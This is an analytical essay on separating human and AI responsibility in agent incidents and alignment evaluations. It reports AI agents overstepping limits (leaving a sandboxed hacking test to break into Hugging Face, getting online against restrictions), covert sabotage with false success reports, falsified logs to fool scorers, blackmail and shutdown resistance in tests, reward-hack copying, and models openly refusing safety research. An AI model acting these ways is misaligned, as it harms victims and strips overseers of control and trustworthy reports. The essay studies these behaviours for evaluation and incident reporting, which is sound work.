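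By contrast, when Mythos 5 saw signs of a real internet just before it committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

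The reminders about scope show that the timing of an instruction can matter as much as its wording. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. These runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a rule that an operator stated in the first message may have had little effect by the end.

The internal research model decided to stop in the original record, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, the model never stopped. The real name apparently made stopping possible, but stopping was still unlikely. A single record can make a model look safer than it is, as this one did, or make a rare failure look typical.

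Anthropic reran the same model from the point where its target shut down, adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model took this option every time within four turns. The lack of this option was therefore probably an important human contribution to the original break-in. The broken command may have mattered in the Opus 4.6 case too, but Anthropic has not rerun that case.

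### Changing the model and keeping the human's part the same

A researcher can also keep the human's input fixed and vary the model. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with 100 simulated exercises, each starting from a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
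| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The humans' part was the same throughout, so it can't explain the gap between 60% and 0%. A prompt that is necessary for one model's attack can be harmless with another model. But a low rate doesn't always mean the model objected to the attack. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they held back. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% attack rate may be an underestimate.

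Anthropic built its own simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The models ranked in a similar order in UK AISI's test, but Anthropic's rate for Mythos 5.1 is about a hundred times the one UK AISI found. Anthropic counted more kinds of acts, including faking an identity, and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. Such percentages therefore mean little outside the test that produced them. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both.

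The difference between models can also depend on the situation. When Anthropic put other models in Mythos 5's place just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back every time, but it almost never held back in the internal research model's place. Each rerun covered only one turn and followed another model's actions, so these results are weak evidence of what Opus 5 would do if it ran the whole task itself.

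In October, Anthropic and UK AISI each published an analysis of the July incident. XenoSpectrum reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models much less aggressive. It also reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that models almost never stopped an attack once they had begun. This is another reason to run the test from more than one point. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped the newer models, but UK AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised they were being tested.

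### When models suspect a test or misreport their reasons

In a rerun, a model that suspects its target is fake may attack more readily than it would in reality, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so far more often. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their main analysis of the July attack for a similar reason.

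The comparison may still be useful if suspicion is equally common in both sets of runs, but the change can itself make the model suspicious. After the researchers added the section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 noticed in at least one run that its summary contradicted itself. A real operator's instruction, given at the start, would not have caused that contradiction.

A model's own explanation of why it acted cannot replace a rerun. In July Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It had shown each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident to separate copies of the same model, without the rest of the record, and they classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the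 model had clearly identified the system as real in about 1% of its actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar bias in answers about the maintainer. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding tool, although human programmers commonly use such tools. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, although the new evidence mostly suggested the opposite. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

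An agent's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to Anthropic's ordinary questions and in 27% when Anthropic promised that no operator would read the reply. Opus 4.7 usually claimed to have permission, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, it conceded every time that it had none. An agent's statement that it was following its prompt, or that it thought nothing was real, is therefore about as reliable as MJ Rathbun's confused account of its operator.

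An investigator also can't dismiss an attack just because the model said its surroundings were fake. Mythos 5 said this in July while targeting real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models suspected the same thing in 0.76% of the company's internal working traffic, none of which was simulated. They recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

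All these reruns involved cybersecurity exercises, so the percentages may not apply to an agent writing reviews or blog posts. The two investigations were not fully independent, because UK AISI and Anthropic shared their findings on the July incident as they worked. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in how its models are judged. Both organizations have arranged for METR, a group that tests AI capabilities, to review their incidents independently.

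## Classifying results in alignment evaluations

In an alignment evaluation, researchers build a situation in which a model could misbehave, whereas a rerun test starts from something an agent has already done. They run the model many times and count how often it misbehaves. The rate depends heavily on what they told the model, so 60% can be alarming or unremarkable.

### Four ways to test for the same act

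The clinical-trial agent overwrote 25 patients' lab results to meet a quota. Researchers could test a model for that kind of falsification in four ways.

| Design | What the agent receives | What falsification would show |
|---|---|---|
| Order | An instruction to change the 25 results | The model can do it and doesn't refuse |
| Target | A quota of 50 eligible patients when only 30 exist | The model will break a rule to meet a target |
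| Opportunity | The same editable records, with no quota | The model does it without a reason from anyone |
| Continuation | A log in which it seems to have changed ten results already | The model carries on with misconduct it finds in its own history |

An order counts as a direct command, and a target counts as goal framing. An opportunity test comes closest to measuring unprompted action. In a continuation test, the idea for the action comes from whoever wrote the log, so the result needs a separate entry for where the idea came from.

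Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about one design from results in another. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a well-known experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. The experimenters told a model to answer wrongly when a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did. They then warned governments about sandbagging, but their result is consistent with models simply following instructions.

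### Turning the pressure up and down

In the benchmark that includes the clinical-trial scenario, Li and colleagues worded each target in two ways, one insistent and one softer. Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 69.2% of runs under the insistent wording and 56.4% under the softer one. Claude Opus 4.7 never broke them in 80 runs. The 56.4% rate is the better guide to how Grok behaves under an ordinary business target.

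Both versions contain a target. Without a neutral baseline that has the same task, tools and editable files but no target, we can't tell how much of Grok's 56.4% the target caused. Each model also attempted each version only once, at a setting that minimises randomness, so a failure under one wording might disappear under a trivially different one.

Ignorance of the rules explains little of this. When Li and colleagues had Grok judge its own runs afterwards, it rated 46 of its 49 violations unethical. Newer models were not reliably better. The overall rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok.

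In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios and varied four inputs: a long-term goal, pressure such as a threat of replacement, hints about how to proceed, and a notice that someone was monitoring the agent. They also included a version with none of these. A run counted as scheming if the agent pursued a goal at odds with its task and concealed it.

With all four inputs off, models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81%. Ruan and colleagues conclude that such goals are the strongest driver of a model's propensity to scheme.

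Their published example makes me less sure that "propensity" is the right word.

The agent in this evaluation audits a bank's security, and its instructions include the long-term goal "to establish persistent access and create dependencies that ensure your continued deployment". An agent that then installs a back door is more or less following its instructions, so the high rates should be classified as close to direct command.

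The baseline has problems too. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had already schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint. They also used a language model to grade the runs. In a comparison with human grades, this grader flagged every run that people had marked as scheming, and 83.03% of its flags were correct. Its overall accuracy was also 83.03%, which is possible only if it flagged every run in the sample. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the grader can recognise a run without scheming, and some of the 22% to 32% may be false alarms.

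Adding a light hint to the goal had uneven effects. Qwen3-32B schemed in 99% of runs with the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 63%, down from 76% with the goal alone. Telling o1 that someone was monitoring its actions but not its reasoning raised its rate from 71% to 76%, so a report should also include what the model was told about supervision. All five models in the study are old by now, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the rates.

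### When nobody mentions the act

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran opportunity tests on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks that it could quietly do badly. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the method, whether a user was present, and whether the work would change the tested model itself or a different one. They found no sabotage by any of the models, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused tasks openly, especially research meant to reduce a model's autonomy.

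Even these tests contained some pressure, which came from a prompt few readers would think to check. Another model played the user and made up the tool results, and it was instructed to look for misalignment. It sometimes made a harmless task more troubling. For example, it turned a project on improving a model's mathematics into one on solving students' homework instead of teaching them, and the tested models sometimes refused. Souly and colleagues removed the instruction for some runs. A full record of an evaluation therefore includes the prompts of every model that took part.

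UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round that covered 297 scenarios and added continuation tests. For these tests, a separate model wrote records of an assistant beginning to sabotage its research. The researchers cut these records off at various points, gave them to the tested model as its own history, and checked whether it corrected the damage or continued the sabotage.

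In the opportunity tests, none of the four models sabotaged anything. In the continuation tests, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. Reporting only that Mythos Preview sabotaged safety research in 7% of tests is incomplete because the rate was zero without the planted history.

The 7% still matters because agents sometimes inherit work from other agents, as some of the institute's agents did in the July incident. Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. When the planted history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI suggests that a model that continues sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but calls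 the connection unclear.

Continuation tests have their own weakness. The model may notice the planted history and behave differently than it would if it took the history as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, investigates whether models can tell that someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages.

A zero in one set of opportunity tests doesn't guarantee a zero in another. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for scenarios in which models fail. In one, an agent at an AI company had to run an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own states. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, in one case by replacing the experiment's key data with zeros and reporting success. It interfered openly in eight more. Eleven other models secretly interfered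 in one of 220 runs combined, though several often interfered openly.

Nobody asked Gemini to interfere, but the scenario gave it a reason. Messages in its workspace showed that it had objected to the experiment twice and that the project lead had then restricted its right to post. This history worked much like a persona file, but Gemini itself decided to interfere and to hide it. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they refined the scenario by trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

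They also separate "harmful compliance", in which a model carries out a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", in which it acts on its own motives against instructions. GPT-5.5 did both in one scenario about a dishonest company founder. In one run, it deleted a $35,000 payment to him from a spreadsheet at his request. In another, it found evidence of the fraud and warned his investors after he had told it to stop. A single "misalignment rate" for that scenario would combine an act the user requested with one he had tried to prevent.

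### The dispute over nudging

Researchers have argued about these distinctions since at least December 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model along with test results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. OpenAI published one of Apollo's prompts, which made the model a traffic manager with the goal of favouring public transport. It included the lines "Nothing else matters. Make sure you achieve YOUR goal at all cost." OpenAI called this "heavy goal-nudging" and said Apollo had designed it mainly to test whether a model was capable of scheming.

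Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* reported that o1 tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases and tried to copy itself and overwrite its replacement in 2%. An addendum explained that these numbers came from runs with instructions to pursue the goal at all costs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it*, cited OpenAI's table of results as evidence that o1 also tried to evade oversight without those instructions. If so, that result is better evidence of the model's own tendencies than the 5% figure.

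Later models still showed some of this behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all sometimes withheld or distorted information relevant to their tasks. By 2026, results varied with the developer and the scenario, as the contrast between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 suggests.

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests led to a similar argument. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the original set-up, in which a model reads e-mails implying that a new system will soon replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Many versions also gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

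*From 8B to Frontier* (2026) repeated the tests on 22 models and also removed the goal conflict. Without that conflict, small models almost never blackmailed anyone. DeepSeek Chat did so in 24% of runs with only the replacement threat, compared with 72% in the standard scenario, so the threat alone was enough to produce some of its blackmail, but not most.

The same study varied the instructions. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the engineer in 91% of ordinary runs, in 71% when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and in 9% when told not to jeopardise human safety. Another version stated that all strategies were acceptable, "including using personal information about stakeholders". This version comes close to suggesting blackmail, so its results shouldn't be pooled with the others.

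The newest Claude and GPT models in the study scored 0% or 1% under every instruction, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 99% in the ordinary version. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in its evaluation. But Willison quotes Anthropic's document on Haiku 4.5, in which the company declined to publish full results because the model so often said it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the blackmail scenario as a test. The low scores are good news about this scenario but weaker evidence about how a model would behave in situations it wouldn't recognise.

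The third argument was about shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to allow a shutdown. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Palisade connected this to old predictions that AI systems would protect themselves to achieve their goals. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, investigated the results with a colleague who read the models' written reasoning, and they concluded that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do.

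Summerfield and colleagues give a related example, in which a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. The model may waver between them. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, but a model instructed both to finish its problems and to shut down faces the same kind of conflict. One way to distinguish confusion from self-preservation is to state which instruction takes priority and run the test again.

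More recent tests don't exactly repeat Palisade's set-up. UK AISI's scenarios included research that threatened the tested model's continued operation, and it found no unprompted sabotage in them. But Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert sabotage recurred in a scenario where an OpenClaw agent faced shutdown.

### What the critics want, and the reply

Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace, who worked with a chimpanzee called Nim, later reviewed recordings of the training sessions and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has similar faults: too many anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories, and language that attributes human intentions to models.

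One example is a famous story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle and lied to him about being blind. A researcher had suggested hiring someone on TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell where the lie came from.

The usual reply is that real users set pressing goals too. Apollo told o1 to achieve a goal at all costs, but didn't tell it to evade oversight. An impatient manager with no bad intentions might easily write such an instruction. The instructions for UK AISI's cyber tests also urged agents not to give up.

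This is a strong reason to test models with pressing goals, but the tests still need a baseline. If a model schemes in 5% of runs both with and without the nudge, rewording prompts will not help, but it might if the model schemes in none of the runs without the nudge. Controls matter less when researchers only want to show that a model can do something, or that a claim such as "this model never blackmails anyone" is false. A single clear case is enough for that, though it doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur.

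### Copying a teammate's cheat

So far, the pressure has come from people or from text they arranged for the model to read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied pressure from other agents. Agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

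Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing what each teammate had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody had told the agents to cheat, but they hadn't come up with the idea entirely by themselves, because Vaid had planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

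He describes the cheating as emerging "spontaneously" in teams whose shared file was still empty, where 33% of agents cheated in the first round. But he traces most of it to one sentence, which told the teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents in teams without it. By the formula for rerun tests, the sentence raised the cheating rate by 38 points and accounted for about 87% of the cheating. The two groups also differed in whether the agents had teammates, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the sentence's effect, but the low rate among lone agents in the first experiment supports the same conclusion.

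On the seven-point range, all of this is goal framing, because cheating was a means of passing the tests, but the origin of the cheating changed. A teammate's code could supply a working method, and the "accepted" label could act as permission. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the code. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat then cheated.

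The effect depended on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. The gap nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An evaluation of a single agent working alone would have missed most of this.

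### A format for reporting results

A useful report gives a separate rate for each degree of involvement and notes any that nobody tested. It includes a neutral baseline and the full text of everything the model received, such as planted files, other agents' messages and the prompts of any model that played a user. It also states who or what first suggested the act, how the grader performed on innocent runs, and how often the model mentioned being tested.

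Here is the central part of such a report, based on Vaid's experiments, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The act in question is passing the faulty test by forbidden means.

| Degree of involvement | What the agent received | Source of the idea | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | An order to cheat | Operator | Not tested |
| Persona setup | A file describing a rule-breaking character | Operator | Not tested |
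| Goal framing (baseline) | The problem, the tests and the rule, working alone | Agent | 7% |
| Goal framing | The same, plus the sentence about acceptance | Agent, encouraged by the operator's wording | 44% |
| Goal framing | A shared file with only honest work | Agent | 4% |
| Goal framing | A shared file with an accepted cheat | Another agent | 94% |
| Goal framing | An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning | Another agent | 82% |
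| Open permission | Access to the code but no task | Agent | Not tested |
| Unprompted action | A task that cheating would not help with | Agent | Not tested |

The prompt column only summarises each prompt; a real report would attach the complete text. The baseline is neutral about teammates and acceptance, but it includes a test that code can't pass without cheating, so the 7% isn't a rate of unprompted cheating.

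The empty first row matters because a rate under direct command would show whether a model with a low score is declining to do something or is unable to do it. In *From 8B to Frontier*, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone, apparently because it couldn't carry out the plan coherently, yet it leaked secrets in 49% of runs.

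## Writing human involvement into incident reports

An evaluator can attach the full prompt to a report because the evaluator wrote it. But when an agent causes trouble outside a test, the first person to report it is often a victim who has never seen the prompt and may not know whose agent it was. If the report form has no field for human involvement, nobody is likely to add that information later.

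### What current forms ask

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public catalogue of more than a thousand risks taken from published lists. It classifies the cause of each risk using three fields: entity (human, AI or other), intent (whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (before or after deployment). MIT researchers designed these fields for risks described in documents, which can often be classified only broadly, but have since applied them to real incidents.

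A field that allows only "human" or "AI" hides differences between the versions of Marta's restaurant review. Someone filling in the form would enter "human" for the review she dictated and "AI" for the one nobody asked for. They would probably also enter "AI" for the one she ordered in a single line, because a model made up the accusation of rudeness, but someone else could reasonably enter "human". The intent field doesn't help, because it doesn't specify whose goal counts. When Marta only wanted her deposit back, she didn't expect a review, but the agent posted one as leverage.

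The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs and fills mostly from press reports, lists an alleged developer, an alleged deployer and alleged victims for each incident. Separating the developer from the deployer is an improvement, but the deployer's name doesn't show what the deployer told the agent to do. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has added a three-level autonomy rating to some entries: a person chooses each action, a person can watch and override, or neither. This rating covers only supervision, so the review that Marta dictated and scheduled for 3 a.m. could get the most autonomous level.

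The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025. Seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, and these cover basics such as the date, a description, and the type and severity of harm, so someone could complete all seven without mentioning a prompt.

Reporting laws mostly cover speed and severity. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes, which helps anyone who wants to do a rerun test. The Act originally set a starting date of August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems,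 in some cases to August 2028, so providers need to check the date for their kind of system.

A separate EU duty has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The voluntary code of practice for these developers comes closest to covering what the human did, because signatories promise a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs that led to the model's output and any failure of safeguards.

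California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item shows when the developer was also the operator, but the developer doesn't have to state what its staff had asked the model to do.

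### Asking what was switched on

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order, in the version that took effect in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes if the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Nobody has to decide first whether the automation was to blame. For example, if another driver rear-ends a robotaxi at a red light and somebody is hurt, the company has to report it.

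The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system gives up control just before impact. In 2022 the regulator described 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than a second before impact. A report that listed only who was driving at the moment of impact would often have listed the human.

A similar rule for agents could require a report if an agent had been running with access to the affected system during, say, the day before the harm. The operator would then list every message a person sent the agent in that window. The operator can get these answers from a log, whereas "Was it autonomous?" calls for an opinion. A fixed window would miss a persona file written months earlier, so the form should also list the standing text and settings in force, with their dates. If a run lasts longer than a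 day, the window should start when the run did.

The comparison with cars is limited because a car company can usually tell that the car was its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took about a week to find out.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model the agents were using, but thought it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the description of the attack as autonomous on July 20.

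The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and had been taking an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face had accurately reported what it could see. It had recorded more than 17,000 events, far too many for a person to have typed each one. But from inside the victim's systems, a criminal's agent looks much like an agent that has escaped from a developer's test. In both of its guesses about the model, the company assumed that an attacker had chosen it.

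The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a flaw that it must exploit to obtain a hidden answer. People had therefore asked the agents to hack within limits, which the agents exceeded. OpenAI's part was to frame the goal, which it had made hard to reach honestly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

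To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses for customers and let some agents work on a problem for far longer than its products do. It gave them an internal service for installing software, with shared log-in details. It did not give them internet access, which UK AISI had allowed in its own test that month, or permission to communicate with one another, but the agents found ways to get online and to exchange messages.

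OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on this test. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Staff had also seen earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded the software service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator-level control of it. The company blocked the routes it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

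On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. After another internal alert on July 19, OpenAI found Hugging Face log-in details among files its agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident only when they compared notes on July 20.

### How the agents' reasons changed in the telling

OpenAI described the agents in its July statement as trying to steal the test's solutions. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Reports published on August 26 corrected both accounts.

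Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make their answers look honestly earned.

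The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI quotes one agent's reasoning, which described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". Another agent held back until it got a go-ahead on the board, which it treated as authorisation even though the message came from an agent. Some agents refused to take part.

If an incident report is updated without dates, readers can't tell how much of this people learned late. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues for dated corrections, which preserve what each organisation knew at the time and why its account changed.

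### A record with separate entries

Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes the human's part in one sentence: "No human directed the attack." That is true as far as anyone has shown, but it would also be true if OpenAI had watched the test closely and stopped it on June 27.

MIT's three fields don't describe the incident any better. The entity would be AI. The intent would be unintentional if judged by OpenAI's goal, but intentional if judged by the agents' goal. The timing has no single answer either, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, while the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a commercial product.

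A more useful record would have separate entries for where the idea came from, what the agent was allowed to do, who was supervising it, what the operator knew, and what the operator did afterwards, and would give a confidence level for each. Here is that record for the Hugging Face incident, based on what was known after the August reports.

| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | OpenAI staff asked for hacking inside a closed test. Agents came up with attacking Hugging Face, and hundreds joined after reading other agents' messages. | Fairly high: outsiders read many of the agents' records, but OpenAI had not published the prompt |
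| Permissions | Agents could run code and install software through an internal service. OpenAI meant to block the internet and contact between agents. Customer safeguards were off. | Fairly high: OpenAI described its own settings, and they are unflattering |
| Supervision | General security monitoring was on. Monitoring of the agents' reasoning was off. No person approved the attack or is known to have watched it. | Medium: this depends mostly on OpenAI's account |
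| What the operator knew | Some staff knew of the message board and forbidden internet access before July. OpenAI learned of its link to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20. | Medium: outsiders did not check who knew what |
| Response afterwards | OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. It later shut down the main model. | High for the public dates, medium for internal steps |

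The operator's knowledge needs its own row because it did not match the level of supervision in this case. Nobody seems to have been watching on July 11, but people at OpenAI had known for weeks that agents in these tests were getting around their restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

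The entry should name the role of each person or team that knew something, and the date, rather than say only that "OpenAI knew." The responders on June 27 had linked the alert to the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. Without these details, a company could truthfully write that it was unaware when it means only that its executives were unaware.

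The permissions entry can also support a causal estimate. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. By the formula for rerun tests, a hundredfold fall means that the test set-up accounted for at least 99% of the break-ins. People's choices about the set-up therefore had a very large effect, even though none of those choices was an instruction to attack anyone. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and the customer version changes several things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

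### How far to trust each entry

Each entry should have its own confidence rating, because the evidence for some entries can be much better than for others. Wijk and colleagues saw over a thousand transcripts, which are good evidence of what the agents did and what reasons they gave. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, and they had not seen its report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A single rating for the whole incident would be either too low for what the transcripts show or too high for the company's account of who knew what.

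Even the transcripts may not be fully reliable, because the agents looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they checked contained tool calls that an agent had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the records, but the form should include both.

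The missing prompt is a more serious gap. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack* that OpenAI left the prompt out of its 37-page report. She adds that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which a company may use as they are or rewrite, and that OpenAI did not respond when she asked about this. If the prompt urged the agents never to give up, the origin entry should include that. If it told them to stay inside the test, the agents look worse and OpenAI somewhat better. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing one paragraph of text.

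### Spain's first notification

The Hugging Face record is unusually full because the operator came forward. Most forms will probably contain less, as in a case from Spain. In September 2026 the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) announced its first notification of a data breach carried out with an AI agent. The agent had logged in to a company's application, found a flaw, changed personal data and reached invoices.

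Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, introduced the case as a breach blamed on an agent "acting on its own". Markovic quotes the Spanish regulator's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, who was more careful. He wrote of "attacks supported by artificial intelligence" and warned that all the information came from the affected organisation and needed further analysis. Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, also treated the agent's role as an allegation.

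*AI That Acts Alone Doesn't Decide Alone* (Parker, 2026) says the notification described a third party using the agent as a tool. If so, a person probably supplied the goal and the agent found its own way in. Parker adds that nobody has published the model's name, the person's instructions, the agent's permissions or how closely anyone supervised it.

On the proposed record, the origin entry would be "an unidentified third party, according to the victim", with low confidence. The entries for permissions, supervision and the operator's knowledge would all be "unknown". Those entries are worth the longer form because "unknown" is more accurate than "autonomous" and helps investigators see what to look for. The victim's form would also need a field for explaining how the victim inferred that an agent was involved.

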